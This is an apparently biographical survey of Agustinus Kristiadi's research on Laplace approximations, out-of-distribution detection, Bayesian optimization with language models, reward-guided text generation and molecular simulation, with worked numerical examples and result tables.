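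This training took about 20 seconds. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the false positive rate at the 95 percent threshold from 48.5 to 39.5 percent, but on MNIST the calibration error rose from 12.6 to 14.8 percent.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also tried using out-of-distribution images during training. The simplest of their four versions adds a "none of the above" class, which softmax lacks, and trains the network to assign unrelated images to it. With a Laplace approximation over all the layers, this lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.6 to 20.1 percent, while accuracy fell from 94.8 to 94.0 percent.

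Most of this gain probably comes from the additional images. Outlier exposure, a non-Bayesian method that trains on the same kind of data, had a false positive rate of 22.8 percent. The method also lacks a main advantage of the Laplace approximation, since it requires training with the additional images and can't correct a finished network.

### The objection to a single Gaussian

The main objection to the Laplace approximation is that it covers only one of the posterior's many peaks, and may fit even that one badly. Daxberger and colleagues accept that the approximation is local, but argue that this may matter less than expected, since their method does well against methods that explore several peaks. They cite a conjecture by Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov that the complicated relation between weights and predictions explains this. However, the deep ensemble's better detection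 scores suggest that covering several peaks does help.

One remedy is a mixture of Laplace approximations, which Eschenhagen, Daxberger, Hennig and Kristiadi proposed in 2021. It places a Gaussian around each of several peaks and combines their predictions. This requires several trained networks, and Kristiadi notes in his thesis that storing many large Gaussians takes a lot of memory. The normalizing flow is more compact, but it starts from one peak and mainly corrects the shape of the distribution there.

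A Laplace approximation can give well-calibrated predictions even when its Gaussian is inaccurate. In his thesis, Kristiadi used two methods to compute a last-layer Laplace approximation's predictions on images of clothing. The probit formula gave a calibration error of 3.3 percent. Averaging 10,000 samples, which should be closer to what the Gaussian implies, gave 10.5 percent. He explains that Laplace approximations often make large networks underconfident, while the probit formula ignores correlations between class scores and so raises confidence again. The two errors partly cancel here, but they are not guaranteed to do so on other data.

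Measuring the approximation's error directly would be better. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2025) derives error bounds that are computable from a finite dataset without knowing the true parameters. The bounds cover the error in the posterior's mean and covariance, which users usually report. They also cover the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the posterior and under the Gaussian. With d parameters and n observations, the leading term of that bound is proportional to d/√n.

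With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d/√n is about 11 for a last layer with 2,560 weights and about 12,000 for all 2.75 million weights. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound would be useless unless the constant multiplying this ratio were small.

The bounds also assume that the posterior has a single highest point. A network with several hidden units in a layer violates this assumption, because swapping two units along with their connections gives an equally good setting of the weights. A two-class last-layer approximation fits the theory better, since it amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, and logistic regression is one of the models for which Kasprzak and colleagues compute their bounds. They warn that the calculations can become "onerous" as models grow. Even a good bound for the last layer wouldn't account for the uncertainty in the earlier layers,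 which the method leaves out.

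## Research at the Vector Institute and Western University since 2023

In Toronto, Kristiadi turned from measuring uncertainty to using it in decisions. In his doctoral experiments, he mostly checked whether a network's confidence fell on unfamiliar images. A chemist who can run only 50 experiments, for example, must decide which of 10,000 candidate molecules to make. If the chemist relies on an overconfident model, they may never try the good molecules that it wrongly rates as poor.

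### Bayesian optimization and its pitfalls

*Bayesian optimization* is a way to find the best of many options when each test is expensive. It repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** A model trained on the results so far gives each untested option a predicted value and an uncertainty.
2. **Choose.** A rule called the acquisition function uses both numbers to pick the next option.
3. **Test.** An experiment or a simulation measures the option's true value.
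4. **Update.** The result joins the data, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

Suppose the model predicts a value of 7 for molecule A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a value of 6 for molecule B, with a standard deviation of 2. Always taking the highest prediction means testing A, but B could be much better. *Thompson sampling*, a common acquisition rule, draws one random function from the model, which gives each molecule a value, and picks the molecule with the highest value. If the two predictions are independent, it picks B about 31 percent of the time. If the model were overconfident and gave B a standard deviation of 0.2 as well, Thompson sampling would pick B only about once in 5,000 tries.

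The usual model for the first step is a Gaussian process. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, instead tried a neural network with a Laplace approximation, treating the network as linear in its weights when making predictions. On two standard test functions of two variables, it did at least as well as the Gaussian process. The third task was to find the 784 pixel values of a particular handwritten digit, given only the distance between each guess and the target. The Gaussian process did no better than random guessing, while the Laplace method came close to the target within a few steps. The Gaussian process used a simple covariance function not designed for images, so a more specialized function might have done better.

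The Laplace method took longer to propose each point, but it used less memory because it processed the data in small batches. The Gaussian process could run out of memory after about 800 steps.

The pitfall comes from the same fact as the overconfidence theorem of 2018: far from the data, a ReLU network is linear. Another common acquisition rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the x with the highest value of

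$$\alpha(x) = f(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where f(x) is the prediction, σ(x) its standard deviation and β a positive number. If f rises by 2 and σ by 1 for each unit of x, then with β = 2 the score rises by 4 per unit, and the rule always picks the largest x available. In classification, growing uncertainty offsets the growing score. Here it makes distant points even more attractive. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting limits on x and starting from random points within them, but they present this as a stopgap.

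### Language models and the search for molecules

Searching a fixed list of molecules avoids the problem of an unbounded search, and chemists often work this way because they can make only some of the molecules they can imagine. In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models help to search such lists. The co-authors included Aspuru-Guzik, Poupart and Geoff Pleiss of the University of British Columbia. Training on a lot of chemical text does not make language models reliable at chemistry. When asked for the molecular mass of sulfuric acid, ChatGPT explained the calculation but gave 96.07 instead of 98.08.

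The study covered eight problems, two of which had two goals at once. The smallest list had 392 molecules that change shape under light, and the largest had 10,449 possible drugs that block enzymes called kinases. Others contained candidates for batteries, lasers and solar cells. Every molecule already had a value from earlier physics-based simulations, so Kristiadi and colleagues could run many searches without a laboratory.

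They wrote each molecule as a line of text, such as OS(=O)(=O)O for sulfuric acid, and fed it to a language model. They removed the layer that predicts the next word and averaged the outputs of the layer below it, which gave a list of numbers describing the molecule. A small network with a Laplace approximation then predicted the property of interest from these numbers. Because this network has only one or two outputs, it avoids the huge matrices that a vocabulary of 100,000 words would require.

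The general-purpose models T5, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b tended to do worse than "fingerprints", a much older method that records a molecule's substructures as 1,024 zeros and ones. The two models trained on chemistry, T5-Chem and MolFormer, generally did better than both the general-purpose models and fingerprints. T5-Chem is a language model with 220 million parameters. MolFormer has only 44 million and is not a general language model, but it was trained on about three times as much chemical data and did slightly better on average in the single-goal problems. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that such data may matter more than skill with language, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two models that differ in several ways.

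They also adapted the language models to each task with *LoRA*, which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the version in the study trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. They estimated uncertainty with a Laplace approximation over these numbers and the new output layer. Adaptation improved the search on most problems for both T5 and T5-Chem, but it made T5-Chem worse on the solar-cell problem. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to using nearly the same training settings throughout, as many users would.

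A rival approach, which needs no training, prompts GPT-4 with some measured molecules to predict another and uses the spread of several answers as the uncertainty. T5-Chem with a Laplace approximation found better molecules and could run on an ordinary graphics card. The GPT-4 searches cost $75.81 for five runs of 15 steps on a list of only 200 molecules. Kristiadi and colleagues estimated that full-length runs on the complete list of 1,407 would cost about $20,000.

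That comparison used one small dataset, and its prices and models date from early 2024. Today's general-purpose models are far more capable, so the study is better evidence for training on chemical data than against using large models. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) revisits the question. According to Kristiadi's *Publication List*, he has since co-authored workshop papers on expert feedback during a search and on the pitfalls of Bayesian optimization for materials.

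### An extra class for distant inputs

Kristiadi returned to his thesis problem, the overconfidence of neural networks far from their training data, without using Bayesian methods. He worked with Poupart and Ahmad Rashid, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at AISTATS in 2024, adds a "none of the above" class whose score must eventually exceed the others as inputs move away from the training data.

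The ordinary class scores are linear in the network's last-layer features, φ(x). The extra class, number k + 1, uses their squares:

$$z_{k+1}(x) = w^\top \phi(x)^2 + b, \qquad w > 0$$

Suppose there is one feature, φ, the highest ordinary score is 2φ, and the extra score is 0.1φ². The ordinary class leads by 20 to 10 when φ is 10, but the extra class leads by 1,000 to 200 when φ is 100.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, no ordinary class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit, though this result alone would still allow a probability of 0.999. For ReLU networks, they also prove that, under a mild condition, the extra class has the highest probability for almost every input that moves far enough away.

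The method, PreLoad, needs additional training on unrelated images, and the researchers used 300,000 random pictures for this. The table gives false positive rates for networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. "Distant noise" means random images multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Distant noise | Six sets of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
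| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian mixture on the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The ordinary extra class, which Kristiadi had used in his thesis, does as well as PreLoad on the unfamiliar images. The training pictures therefore probably account for most of the improvement there, while the squared features solve the problem of distant inputs. PreLoad is simpler to use than a Bayesian network because it predicts in a single pass and has no posterior to approximate. But someone who wants to leave a trained network unchanged can't use it.

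### Steering text one word at a time

Rashid, Poupart and Kristiadi then worked on making language models follow human preferences. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. A *reward model* learns from these pairs to give preferred responses higher scores. Training the language model to produce high-scoring responses then takes a lot of computation.

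*Reward-guided text generation* leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model while it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the method adjusts the probability of each candidate token v:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y)\; e^{\beta\, r(x, y, v)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the text so far, π_ref the original model's probability, r the reward for the text including v, and β the strength of the steering. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0 and 1, then with β = 1 their probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64.

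In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a fault in this approach. A reward model trained only on complete responses can give any score to an unfinished one. For example, it could score every unfinished text as zero and still rank all the complete responses correctly, which would leave the language model without guidance until its last token. Kristiadi and Poupart jointly supervised the work, which appeared in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models.

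This criticism applies directly to ARGS, a method by Maxim Khanov and colleagues. It applies less well to *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), by Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel, because their training loss covers every partial text. Rashid and colleagues nevertheless group the two together at one point.

Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on the beginnings of responses and assumes that the beginning of a better response is also better. On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for reinforcement learning. On dialogue, its advantage over ARGS was well within the margin of error (−0.88 against −0.97). Generating ten complete responses and keeping the one with the highest reward did much better, at 0.17, but required far more computation.

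Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in their ICML paper *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that the assumption behind PARGS can also fail. Suppose the best response and two bad ones start with the word "First", while a mediocre response starts with "Well". The mediocre response loses to the best one but beats the two bad ones. Responses starting with "First" therefore win only one of three comparisons, so PARGS ranks "Well" higher.

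Their new method, FaRMA, gives a partial text the score of its best continuation:

$$V(y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1})$$

It also scores every possible next token in one call to the reward model, whereas PARGS needs a separate call for each of ten candidates. The next table shows the results for summaries with a small Llama model. PPO and DPO train the language model itself, and the times exclude training.

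| Method | Average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |

FaRMA is much faster than the other guided methods, but still slower than a model that has had the extra training. It mainly appeals to people who lack the resources for that training or whose preference data change often. The rewards come from another reward model, so they are only a proxy for what people would prefer.

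Scoring a text by its best continuation can also overestimate its reward. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, one beginning leads to a reward of 6 or −6, with equal probability before steering, and another always leads to 4. FaRMA gives the first a higher score. This is the right choice with β = 1, because steering makes the good ending almost certain. With β = 0.1, the good ending has a probability of only 77 percent, so the average reward is 3.2, which is less than 4.

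### The argument for Bayesian deep learning

Kristiadi's work with Rashid shows that he does not insist on Bayesian methods, but he also argued for them with 24 co-authors in the ICML 2024 position paper.

In the paper's opening example, Bing Chat was asked whether a compound was called "osmium tetroxide". It said yes and gave its confidence as 100 percent, but the compound was sulfuric acid. The authors argue that Bayesian methods can reduce the risks of such answers, although the example does not test any.

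Their argument is stronger for decisions with little data. A prior can include existing knowledge, and the posterior shows which new data would be most informative. A Bayesian model can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in a single probability. A fair coin and an untested coin may both get a probability of 0.5 for heads, but more throws would help only with the second. The difference matters when a doctor or a chemist can postpone a decision and collect more evidence.

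*Position* acknowledges that computation is a major obstacle and that Gaussian processes remain the preferred Bayesian method in scientific discovery. It also identifies what is arguably the most fundamental flaw of the Laplace approximation, which is that its answer depends on how the parameters are written. For the coin that came up heads 8 times in 10, the approximation in terms of the probability of heads gave a 0.9 percent chance that the coin favours tails. With the same data and prior, the approximation in terms of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives 5.0 percent.

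Deep ensembles are the first challenge to the claim that Bayesian methods are needed. Kristiadi and his co-authors call it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform them. They also point to theoretical links between ensembles and Bayesian inference, so an ensemble's success does not clearly count against the Bayesian view. Temperature scaling, which did well in Kristiadi's own tests, is harder to reconcile with that view. Conformal prediction, another alternative, gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Kristiadi and his co-authors object that it requires the order of the data not to matter, which is often false for data collected over time.

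The case for Bayesian methods is stronger in Bayesian optimization than in ordinary classification, because the model must guide the choice of the next experiment. Vincent Fortuin, who also co-wrote the position paper, wrote the summary of a 2024 seminar on the wider question, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, announced a follow-up workshop for October 2025.

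### Work since the move to Western

Kristiadi's most prominent paper since joining Western is about simulating the motion of atoms. Standard simulations compute the forces on all the atoms, move them forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeat, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. *FlashMD* (Bigi, Chong et al., 2025) uses a neural network to predict the atoms' positions and momenta after a single step 10 to 100 times as long. Kristiadi's coauthors Filippo Bigi, Sanggyu Chong and Michele Ceriotti work at EPFL in Lausanne.

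Skipping the forces also removes some of the physics that keeps a simulation realistic, so Bigi and colleagues rescale the momenta after each stride to keep the total energy constant. Correct sampling of a material's states also requires symplecticity, a geometric property which implies that the motion preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta. Training the network to satisfy this property would require the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, about nine million numbers for 1,000 atoms. They call this impractical and check the simulated results instead. They report that the method reproduces both equilibrium and time-dependent properties.

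Uncertainty estimates can flag arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data, for which the network may predict impossible motion. They should also account for chaos. Tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially, so beyond some stride length no network can predict the exact path. Kristiadi describes the result as an "uncertainty-aware foundation model".

Kristiadi is the last author of *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper with Tristan Cinquin and Pleiss. A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution, and tree search uses the scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. This is similar to reward-guided text generation, but with solution steps in place of tokens. In 2025 he also wrote a monograph as sole author, *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making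 Algorithms*. As of May 2026, his publication list had no papers from 2026.

Kristiadi's teaching at Western includes CS 9840, a course on probabilistic generative AI, in the winter term of 2026. Two master's students and two undergraduates have joined his group to write theses. He was sponsorship chair for AISTATS and program chair for ProbML in 2026, and he helped organize AABI, a symposium on approximate Bayesian inference, each year from 2024 to 2026. As an area chair for ICML in 2025 and AISTATS in 2025 and 2026, he oversaw the review of a group of papers.
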